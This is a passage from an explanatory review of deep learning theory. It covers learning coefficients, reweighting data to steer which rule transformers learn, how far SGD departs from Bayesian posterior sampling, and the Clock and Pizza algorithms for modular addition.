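They recorded all the networks' outputs on sequences from one shared task throughout training, then found the directions in which these outputs varied most. This let them follow the behaviour without specifying the two predictors in advance. The second direction separated ridge regression from memorisation, and with more tasks the networks' paths bent increasingly towards ridge regression. Random drift can also produce curved paths in this kind of analysis, so they relied on the bends only because these matched the changes in loss on new tasks.

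The log-odds formula suggests an explanation with three cases:

| Number of training tasks | Memorising compared with ridge regression | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorising |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge regression first, then memorising |
| Many | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge regression until very late |

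To test the explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the fully trained networks. For networks trained on many tasks, the LLC approached that of the network trained on unlimited tasks, which they took as the value for ridge regression. Among the networks that memorised, the LLC rose with the number of tasks. It passed the ridge regression value at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared, as the explanation requires.

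Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising, even though each additional task should give the network more to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have approximated the memorising predictor incompletely.

Carroll and colleagues could not measure some of the quantities in the explanation. The LLC is a property of weights in a particular architecture, so the two ideal predictors do not have one. With many tasks, no network reached the memorising solution, so there were no weights to sample around. The claim that this solution has a much higher LLC is therefore an extrapolation. Carroll and colleagues also used the formula only qualitatively and did not use the measured losses and LLCs to calculate when a network should switch.

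LLC estimates during training gave mixed support. At some task counts in the lower part of the intermediate range, the LLC rose sharply around the time the network moved away from ridge regression. At higher counts in this range, the rise was weak or absent. The LLC fell late in training in almost all the networks, which may have hidden the rise. All the networks also started from the same initial weights, so the study does not show how much the detour depends on the seed.

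As in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, networks should eventually memorise whenever memorising has the lower loss, yet those trained on 362 or more tasks never switched from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues considered several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training. Smaller networks stopped memorising at slightly lower numbers of tasks, which suggests that capacity plays some part. Another possibility is that gradient training differs from Bayesian inference here, and they leave the question open.

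Transitions in the opposite direction, where some networks first memorise and later switch to a simpler solution with equal loss, are harder for the theory to explain. The two main terms of the free energy favour the simpler solution from the start, so only the smaller terms could explain why it appears late.

### Two rules for brackets

In the regression task, the two solutions differ in loss, but *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies a task from earlier work in which two solutions both fit the training data perfectly. A transformer reads up to 40 brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in "(())()". The training data leave out all sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, such as "())(". The data therefore fit both the Nested rule, which accepts only correctly nested sequences, and the Equal-Count rule, which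 accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned. A network that follows Nested rejects them and has an accuracy near 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data, one for each combination of 10 seeds and 10 data orderings. Most learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested, with a mean accuracy of 0.310. This implies a split of roughly 31 Nested networks to 69 Equal-Count ones. The split would be exact if every network scored 0 or 1, but not all networks follow a rule perfectly. In an earlier set of trained networks, the three closest to Nested scored about 0.91.

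Both rules have a training loss near zero, so the theory's prediction depends on their LLCs, which depend on the data. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to change the LLCs without adding any sequence on which the rules disagree. They first measured susceptibilities, the rates at which posterior averages change when the training data shift slightly towards one example. In this task, a susceptibility indicates whether giving a sequence more weight in the training data would raise or lower a solution's LLC. They estimated it from how the loss on that sequence varied with the total loss as they sampled the network's weights around their trained values, which avoided retraining the network for every sequence.

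Patterning is their name for using these measurements in reverse, to find the change in the data that would produce a desired change in the network. To favour Nested, the data should raise the LLC of Equal-Count and lower that of Nested. If the two rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the smallest sufficient change gives each sequence x extra weight in proportion to

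χ(x, Equal-Count) − χ(x, Nested)

where χ is the susceptibility. Reversing the sign favours Equal-Count.

Wang and Murfet calculated this difference for 1,024 training sequences, using the three earlier networks closest to each rule. Two recognisable types stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))", and should raise the LLC of Nested. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones for at least half the sequence, as in "))(())". These should raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Both rules reject both types, so adding them does not show which rule is correct.

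The researchers generated thousands of each type and used them to replace other incorrect sequences. They measured how the new data changed the LLCs of existing networks, then trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | LLC of Equal-Count | LLC of Nested | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.004 |
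| More "almost equal" sequences | fell | fell much more | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" sequences, the share that learned Nested rose to about half, estimated with the same rough conversion from accuracy.

### What the reweighting supports

The first intervention worked as designed: it raised the LLC of the targeted rule, left the other nearly unchanged, and stopped the networks from learning the targeted rule. The second also changed behaviour in the intended direction, but the added sequences lowered both LLCs instead of raising that of Equal-Count as predicted. The gap between the LLCs still shifted towards Nested, which agrees with the theory's prediction about odds. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes. In the first intervention, for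 example, "almost nested" sequences replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect sequences, whereas only about 500 in 100,000 random sequences are "almost nested".

The proportions of runs are difficult to interpret as posterior odds. With 200,000 training sequences and equal losses, an LLC gap of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1, so almost every network should learn the same rule. Odds of 69 to 31 correspond to a gap of only about 0.07, unless the smaller terms in the free energy offset a larger gap. The interventions therefore support a link between lower LLC and more frequent learning, but they don't show that the formula gives the right frequencies. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis that gradient training finds the solutions the posterior favours.

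The interventions also changed the gradients from the first step, so training dynamics could explain the same result. An "almost nested" sequence breaks the nesting rule only in its last two brackets. This may be hard to detect for a network that is just beginning to track nesting, while one that counts brackets can reject the sequence as easily as any other whose counts differ by two. Counting might then reduce the loss sooner and leave little error from which to learn nesting. The outcome would then depend on which rule develops faster, and the LLC might be correlated with that speed without causing the outcome.

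Changing the order of the data could help to separate the two accounts. Researchers could train two groups of networks on the same sequences, putting the added ones first for one group and last for the other. The posterior does not depend on the order of the examples, so a large difference between the groups would mean that the posterior for the full data set cannot be the whole explanation.

Wang and Murfet also used patterning on a language model with two attention layers and 3 million weights. They targeted the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They identified the tokens most closely associated with this circuit and changed how much those tokens counted in the loss. Giving them zero weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form earlier. This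 shows that susceptibilities can identify the data behind a circuit, but it does not help to decide between the two accounts, because any theory of training would predict that a network is less likely to learn to copy repeated text if doing so does not reduce its loss. The measurements also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The bracket experiment concerns rules that give different answers outside the training data, so it does not test whether the LLC can predict a choice between mechanisms that agree on every input. In principle it could, because two regions of weight space can implement the same function with different LLCs. Levine poses a problem of this kind for a one-hidden-layer network that performs modular addition. In one family of exact solutions, each active neuron uses waves of a single frequency, and trained networks have learned essentially the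 same algorithm. It is not known whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest LLC must have this form. Levine suggests starting with addition modulo 5 and nine hidden neurons.

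## How far gradient training departs from sampling the posterior

The formulas for program length and the LLC both rank solutions by posterior probability. They predict what networks learn only if training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to that probability. Researchers can test this by training the same network many times and counting how often each solution appears.

### Counting the functions that training finds

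Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. For a training set S and a function f that fits it, they compared two probabilities:

P_SGD(f | S) = the share of training runs that end at f

P_B(f | S) = the share of random weight settings that compute f, among all those that fit S

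P_B is the posterior of a learner whose prior is the distribution of starting weights. Its odds between two functions that fit S are therefore the ratio of how often a random, untrained network computes each one.

Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned from 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times, stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded its answers on the 100 test images.

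Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so P_B could not be estimated by drawing weights and checking them. The estimate instead used the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the outputs of random networks follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior can be sampled directly.

The SGD runs and the posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each. A function's probability under SGD and its posterior probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The two probabilities were also correlated for four other optimisers, including Adam, for convolutional networks classifying pictures of clothes, and for an LSTM classifying film reviews.

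SGD matched the posterior much less closely when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Its average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior sample, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD found nearly all the functions the posterior favoured, but most of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

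The correlation also became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. A theoretical version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, missed functions that about a third of the SGD runs produced. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the step size is responsible.

None of these networks was a transformer, and the experiment compared only functions, so two networks that gave the same 100 answers counted as one solution even if they used different mechanisms. A factor of ten is small when posterior probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it could turn an even split between two rules into odds of 10 to 1.

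### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that training favours solutions that occupy more of weight space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calculates that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights occupies 2ᴺ times the volume. With 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume of the region around a network's trained weights where its predictions barely change. They found how far this region extends in random directions, then used those distances to calculate the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it. For Pythia 31M, a small transformer language model, they estimated this probability at one in 10^360,000,000, allowing predictions to change by up to 0.01 nats.

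They also trained an image classifier to fit its training data while doing badly on another set of images. The region around this "poisoned" network was smaller than the region around a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the experiment only compared the sizes of the two regions. It didn't test whether training reaches regions in proportion to their size, which the hypothesis also requires. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds that there could be even flatter minima that gradient descent never finds.

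The strongest form of the hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker form, in which the chance that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's total prior probability, but the distribution of weights inside the region can differ from the posterior.

Direct tests have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes one in which Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified up to 32 training examples correctly. These networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and a different sampling method, and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, or better.

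Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. To count the weight settings at each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they used a random walk called the Wang–Landau algorithm. At each step, it proposes flipping a few weights and accepts the change with probability

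min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate of the number of settings at each combination, and A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the change. The algorithm raises the estimate for a combination each time the walk visits it, which makes further visits less likely. When the walk spends about equal time at all combinations, the estimates have the right proportions.

Across three architectures and two image datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when there is little data and that volume matters more as data increase. This fits the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues found with more images.

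The network's width and depth may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of neural networks, when the width is large compared with the depth. The same study found that deep networks behaved very differently.

### A test with attention

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on a transformer component. They trained a single attention head to output the previous token at each position, which is the first step in an induction circuit. Their theory gives the posterior over the matrix G of attention weights, after averaging over all the weights that could produce it. It does not use the usual infinite-width limit, in which networks learn no new features.

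The researchers assumed that G is a mixture of two patterns:

G = c₁U/L + c₂C/√L

Here L is the sequence length, U is a matrix of ones, which attends to every position equally, and C is the matrix that attends only to the previous position. The posterior then depends only on the numbers c₁ and c₂. With few training sequences, it favours uniform attention because the prior outweighs the evidence. At about 300 sequences, the most probable pattern jumps to one with much more copying.

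The transition appeared both in samples from the posterior and in networks trained with Adam. In the trained networks, attention was uniform with 20 sequences, began to show the copying pattern with 300 and copied sharply with 800. Without the softmax, the transition was more gradual in both the theory and the networks.

This supports a posterior theory at the level of an internal computation. The amount of data varies in both the theory and the training runs, so the two can be compared directly, unlike in the experiment with pentagons and hexagons.

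However, the network was very simple, with no MLP or residual stream, and its training target was the output of the copying step itself. Uniform attention and copying also have different losses, so the experiment does not test how training chooses between equivalent mechanisms. Near the transition, the posterior has two separate peaks, and a training run could remain at the lower one. Lavie and colleagues calculate which pattern the posterior favours and treat whether an optimiser reaches it as a separate question.

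### Local search and fair selection

Conditioning a prior on data means considering all weight settings, however far apart, and keeping those that fit. Gradient descent starts from one setting and moves downhill on the loss. An online post, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, argues that these are therefore typically completely different learning algorithms, and that the success of networks trained by SGD is little evidence about what a Bayesian network would learn, and vice versa.

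The post also questions the infinite-width limit, which Mingard and colleagues used for their posterior. Its author suspects that infinitely wide networks generalise poorly on functions of true-or-false inputs because they don't learn intermediate variables, but says the calculations behind this are only loosely worked out.

In reply to the general objection, Scherlis and Belrose argue that the optimiser only has to select low-loss weights reasonably fairly relative to the prior, rather than perform Bayesian inference, because the architecture already gives simple functions more of weight space. Random starting weights spread the runs across regions, and the optimiser then has to avoid strongly favouring small regions over large ones.

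Mingard and colleagues make a similar argument. They distinguish the volume of weights that compute a function from the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If two functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the function with the larger volume will probably have the larger basin too. They compare this to evolution, where structures that many different genomes produce tend to appear first. The comparison suits their experiment because they stopped training at the first perfect fit, before the weights could settle into a stable distribution.

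How much a bias in local search matters depends on how lopsided the posterior is. Suppose one solution has 10³⁰ times the volume of another, and local search favours the smaller one by a factor of 1,000. Training is still 10²⁷ times more likely to find the larger solution. But if the larger solution has only three times the volume, the same bias makes training about 333 times more likely to find the smaller one. Selection in proportion to volume can therefore explain why networks avoid the vast number of functions that generalise badly, but it is a poor guide to which of several solutions with similar volumes they will learn. The experiment with random labels fits this account, because randomising the labels made the posterior less lopsided and training followed it much less closely.

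### Langevin sampling and mixing time

A small change turns gradient descent into a method that does sample from the posterior. Langevin sampling adds random noise to each step:

w′ = w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) z

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, z is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise, and T is a temperature that sets the strength of the noise. For small steps, the weights eventually follow a distribution with density proportional to e^(−L(w)/T). This distribution is the posterior if T = 1 and L is the total loss on the training set minus the logarithm of the prior density. *MCMC* (2025) describes SGD as a way to find a single setting of the weights with low loss, and Langevin sampling as a way to draw samples from a whole distribution.

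The guarantee applies only after the mixing time, the time the distribution of the weights takes to become nearly independent of the starting point. If a ridge of height B separates two low-loss regions, the time to cross it grows roughly as e^(B/T). That factor is about 150 when B/T is 5, and about 5 × 10²¹ when it is 50. Until the sampler has crossed such ridges many times, the share of time it spends in each region depends on where it started.

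Scherlis and Belrose accept that the strong volume hypothesis holds for Langevin sampling in principle, but only with unrealistically long mixing times. According to the online post, a Langevin sampler run for a practical amount of time would probably move to a nearby optimum and stay there, which would make it more like SGD than Bayesian inference. LLC estimates avoid part of this problem because they use Langevin sampling only to explore the region around one trained solution.

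### Finite steps

Several differences between SGD and posterior sampling have approximate formulas. The simplest comes from the step size. For a single weight w with loss ½w² and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.9, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e^(−0.1), about 0.905. Gradient descent moves slightly further because it uses the starting slope for the whole step.

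To first order in η, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of a modified loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

In the example, the modified loss is 0.525w², and gradient flow on it multiplies w by about 0.900. The extra term penalises steep regions of the loss. It is zero at every minimum because the gradient is zero there, so it can change the path training takes, and therefore which minimum it reaches, but it cannot rank the minima.

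### Gradient noise

Random batches add a term that can rank them. Let ℓ be the loss on one example. If each step uses one example, the penalty involves the average squared gradient over the examples, which has two parts:

average of ‖∇ℓ‖² = ‖∇L‖² + variance of ∇ℓ

The variance remains at a minimum if individual examples still pull the weights in different directions, as they do when labels are noisy. It should also remain in language models, because even an ideal predictor cannot foresee every token. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, write the loss that SGD effectively minimises as

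L(w) + η × average of ‖∇ℓ‖²

The constant in front of the penalty differs between derivations. Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different penalties. In the two-weight network, the penalty would favour equal weights if the labels were noisy.

Noise also affects how the weights spread out around a minimum. Langevin noise is equally strong in all directions, and in a direction where the loss has curvature h, it gives the weights variance T/h, which matches the posterior. SGD noise is stronger in high-curvature directions. If its variance is proportional to h, the h cancels and the weights have the same variance T in every direction. Compared with the posterior, they spread too widely in high-curvature directions relative to flat ones. Scherlis and Belrose cite this mismatch as a reason the strong hypothesis fails even within a single region.

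For plain SGD with a batch of B examples, and noise of variance σ² per example, matching the two update rules gives an effective temperature of

T ≈ ησ² / (2B)

Multiplying both the batch size and the learning rate by four should therefore leave the temperature unchanged. Mingard and colleagues varied both on the task of telling odd digits from even ones:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
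|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The second and fourth rows have the same predicted temperature and almost the same error, and the probabilities of the most common functions were also very similar. These runs used Adam, for which the formula is only a rough guide. When Mingard and colleagues used squared error as the loss instead of cross-entropy (the next-token loss applied to image labels), larger batches led to lower test errors. More noise therefore does not always favour solutions that generalise better.

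### Weight decay

Weight decay has a direct Bayesian counterpart. It adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, where μ sets its strength. Over n examples, the total becomes

nL(w) + (nμ/2)‖w‖²

Suppose training minimises the average negative log-likelihood over n examples plus a weight-decay penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖². Multiplied by n, this objective equals, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior density under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nμ) on each weight. With μ = 0.0001, the variance is 1 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. Keeping the same weight decay while adding data therefore narrows the prior, whereas a Bayesian learner would fix its prior in advance.

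Gradient descent with weight decay moves the weights towards a peak of the posterior density, but the posterior probability of a solution also depends on the volume around the peak. Training can therefore converge to a high, narrow peak even if most of the posterior probability lies elsewhere. A theory that includes weight decay in its prior can still predict the wrong solution.

### The choice of optimiser

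Adam divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and learns from a single example with x = (1, 2) and a target of 5. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast and ends at (1, 2). Adam's division cancels this difference, so both weights move equally and end at about (1.67, 1.67).

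Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but for the input (1, 0) they predict 1 and 1.67. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives the higher density to (1, 2) because it has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect solution. The data and the prior are the same for both optimisers, so the posterior cannot explain why they reach different solutions.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a general reason why Adam might generalise worse than SGD in some cases. Simple functions take up a disproportionate share of an architecture's weight space. Optimisers like Adam partly correct for how strongly each weight affects the function, so they may undo some of this advantage. Scherlis and Belrose did not test this explanation.

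In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser had a measurable but secondary effect. Adam and Adagrad found functions with very similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Changing the batch size could offset the difference, since Adam with batches of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128.

### Correcting the posterior for accessibility

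Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a single correction for the regions that SGD has trouble reaching. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material. In open space, a diffusing particle's distance from its start grows as the square root of time. In a porous material it usually grows more slowly:

R(t) ∝ t^(d/(2λ))

Here λ is the LLC, and the "spectral dimension" d describes how quickly the diffusion spreads through the low-loss volume nearby. With a length scale ξ, over which the theory averages out small details, these determine a diffusion coefficient:

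D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

Where D is roughly constant, the model predicts that SGD settles into a distribution with density

p_SGD(w) ∝ e^(−L(w)/D)

Since the posterior for m examples is proportional to ρ(w)e^(−mL(w)), where ρ is the prior density and L the average loss, one can recover it from the SGD distribution:

posterior ∝ ρ(w) × p_SGD(w)^(mD)

Raising a distribution to a power in this way is called tempering, and it sharpens or flattens the distribution. The amount differs between regions because D depends on the LLC.

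For example, if ξ is 0.5, a region where λ equals d has D = 1, and the density at weights whose loss is 1 above the minimum is 37% of the density at the minimum. In a region where λ is twice d, D is 4 and the ratio is 78%. SGD therefore concentrates more tightly around the minimum in the region with the lower LLC. The effect reverses if ξ is greater than 1, so the direction of the correction depends on ξ, which the theory does not fix.

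Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the correction on many small fully connected networks that learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They approximated the posterior by Langevin sampling and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. Tempering with ξ = 0.5 made the two distributions almost coincide, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

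Several values of ξ were compared by how well the theory matched the observed SGD distribution. The result shows that a correction of this form can reconcile the two distributions, but not that the correction could have been calculated before training. The comparison also uses Langevin samples in place of the true posterior, so slow mixing could affect it.

They also continued training three small language models and found that a power law fit the movement of the weights well (R² = 0.98). The fit supports the power law, but it does not independently test how d and λ combine, because they calculated d from the same movement. They did not compare these models with a posterior. They also say the theory is incomplete for optimisers such as Adam, because d can change during training.

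### One representation among many equivalent ones

Even if SGD chose functions exactly as the posterior does, it could still prefer some representations of a function over others. Ziyin and Chuang prove that in one kind of network the gradient-noise penalty leaves only one possible geometry. Their networks have the form

output = M₂W_D … W₁M₁x

where training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D. The fixed, invertible matrices M₁ and M₂ stand for the parts of a larger network before and after them. As in the linear networks whose hidden activations could form an elephant, one layer can undo a distortion that another introduces, so most perfect solutions have different geometries.

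The theorem concerns two such networks, A and B, which may differ in width, depth and fixed matrices. They may also receive the inputs through different invertible transformations. If both networks minimise the loss and, among all solutions with the lowest loss, also minimise the noise penalty, then any hidden layer of A matches any hidden layer of B:

h_A(x) · h_A(x′) = c × h_B(x) · h_B(x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′ and some constant c. The representations are then the same up to rotation and overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang call this a perfect version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models trained on more and more data come to represent it in similar ways.

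A network with two trainable layers shows how the selection works. Suppose it must reproduce two independent signals of equal strength, with equal noise in the two targets, but receives the second signal magnified four times. Let h₁ and h₂ be the strengths of the signals in the hidden layer. The second layer must multiply them by 1/h₁ and 1/h₂ to restore the original strengths. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

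2(h₁² + h₂²) + 17(1/h₁² + 1/h₂²)

The first part comes from the gradients of the second layer, which grow with the hidden activations. The second part comes from the gradients of the first layer, and 17 is the total strength of its inputs (1² + 4²). The formula treats h₁ and h₂ alike, so the penalty is lowest when they are equal. Weight decay instead minimises the sum of squared weights:

h₁² + h₂²/16 + 1/h₁² + 1/h₂²

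This favours a stronger second signal, because the first layer needs only a small weight to produce it.

| Selected by | h₁ | h₂ | Sum of squared weights | Noise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 31.3 |
| Gradient noise | 1.71 | 1.71 | 3.8 | 23.3 |

Both solutions compute the same function. If a second network received the signals at their original strengths, either weight decay or gradient noise would give it equal hidden strengths, so its geometry would match the first network's under gradient noise but not under weight decay.

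Under gradient flow, the solution reached would depend on the starting weights, because they set differences between layers that training conserves. A posterior with a Gaussian prior would give some density to every perfect solution, including those with other geometries. Since all these solutions compute the same function, a preference for simple functions cannot favour one over another.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The target must be a linear function of the input plus noise that is independent of the input and affects every direction of the output. Each layer must be wide enough to represent the target. Ziyin and Chuang study the minimum of the penalised loss as the learning rate approaches zero, where the penalty is a first-order approximation to SGD, but they do not prove that SGD reaches this minimum.

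The match can also fail if the two networks receive different information, are trained on transformed targets, or stop at a saddle point. A finite step size η can also keep training away from the solution that the noise penalty favours, because plain gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η. In real models, the alignment score is only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry.

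One step of the proof does apply to transformers. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so any minimum of the penalised loss must balance the gradients of the two matrices. Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights instead, and Ziyin and Chuang note that improving one kind of balance often worsens the other.

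## Different mechanisms for modular addition

Two transformers that add modulo p can use different algorithms, whereas two linear networks can differ in how they arrange the same signals but not in their algorithm. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Each sum has one right answer, and researchers can check a network on every possible pair. They have described two algorithms, Clock and Pizza, that reach the right answers by different steps.

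### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms place the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a gets the vector

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go round once in order, as on a clock face. If k is 5, they go round five times.

Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two vectors, which makes their angles add:

cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b)

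sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = sin w(a + b)

The network then takes the dot product of this result with the vector for each possible answer c. This gives the answer's logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability:

Clock logit = cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza averages the two vectors instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. An MLP can compute absolute values with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The result is

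Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Clock adds these angles to get 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. Pizza's average has a length of 0.87 and points to 210°, which doubles to 420°. The average for 1 + 1 points the opposite way, to 30°, but doubling that angle also gives 60°.

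For 8 + 2, the two vectors point in opposite directions. Their average is the centre of the circle, so there is no angle to double.

| Sum | Possible answer | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 8 + 2 | 11 | 0.87 | 0 |

Pizza therefore needs several frequencies. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite at one frequency are further from opposite at others. With p = 12, extra frequencies help but are not quite enough. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite at every odd frequency. They coincide at every even frequency, which gives a full-strength signal, but even frequencies cannot distinguish their sum, 10, from 4.

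Another term can break this tie. It averages the vectors at twice the frequency, keeps the angle unchanged and reverses the sign, giving a logit of −cos(w(a − b)) × cos w(a + b − c). For 8 + 2 the first factor is 1, so the correct answer gets a logit of 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports this term in a trained network and calls it an "accompanying pizza".

### Telling the algorithms apart

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises work in which Neel Nanda and colleagues first found the Clock mechanism, in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs for addition modulo 59. Some had normal attention, which a network can use to multiply, and others had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight.

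"The Clock and the Pizza" measures two properties, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings E_a and E_b. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the score is 1. For an exact Clock, the similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. Distance irrelevance is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be near zero for Pizza, because the difference determines the correct logit.

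| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Normal attention (Clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The second network was their standard example of Clock, yet its symmetricity of 0.33 is well above the zero of an exact Clock.

The researchers also removed all but one circle from the embeddings of the Pizza network. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 99.7% with its three main circles, and 100% with the three accompanying circles as well.

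Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and normal attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. As the share of normal attention rose, networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, whose weights are single numbers at any width. There were exceptions even with fully normal attention, as after several tries they trained a network of width 1,024 that both measures classified as Pizza.

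Some networks fell between the two algorithms. The researchers suggest that such a network could use some circles for Clock and others for Pizza. In one network with normal attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared.

The data and the right answers were the same throughout these experiments, so a theory based only on the data source cannot predict the switch. A Bayesian theory with a prior over weights might predict it, because changing the attention changes which functions the weights compute.

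These results describe only a minority of the trained networks, because the researchers excluded those whose embeddings did not form nearly perfect circles. This left 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out their algorithms.

### Angle doubling as numerical integration

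Zhong and colleagues had worked out what the MLP in Pizza networks computes, mostly by running it on all inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how the MLP doubles the angle. They studied transformers with constant attention, again on addition modulo 59.

Almost every neuron in their main network had one dominant frequency. It responded most strongly when the average vector pointed in a particular direction, and it raised the logits of answers at about twice that angle. The preferred directions were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral over all directions φ. Leaving out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, this integral is

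∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

Each neuron provides one rectangle under the curve. The sum over the main network's neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the error without running the MLP on every input, but it was much looser, at 48% to 70%.

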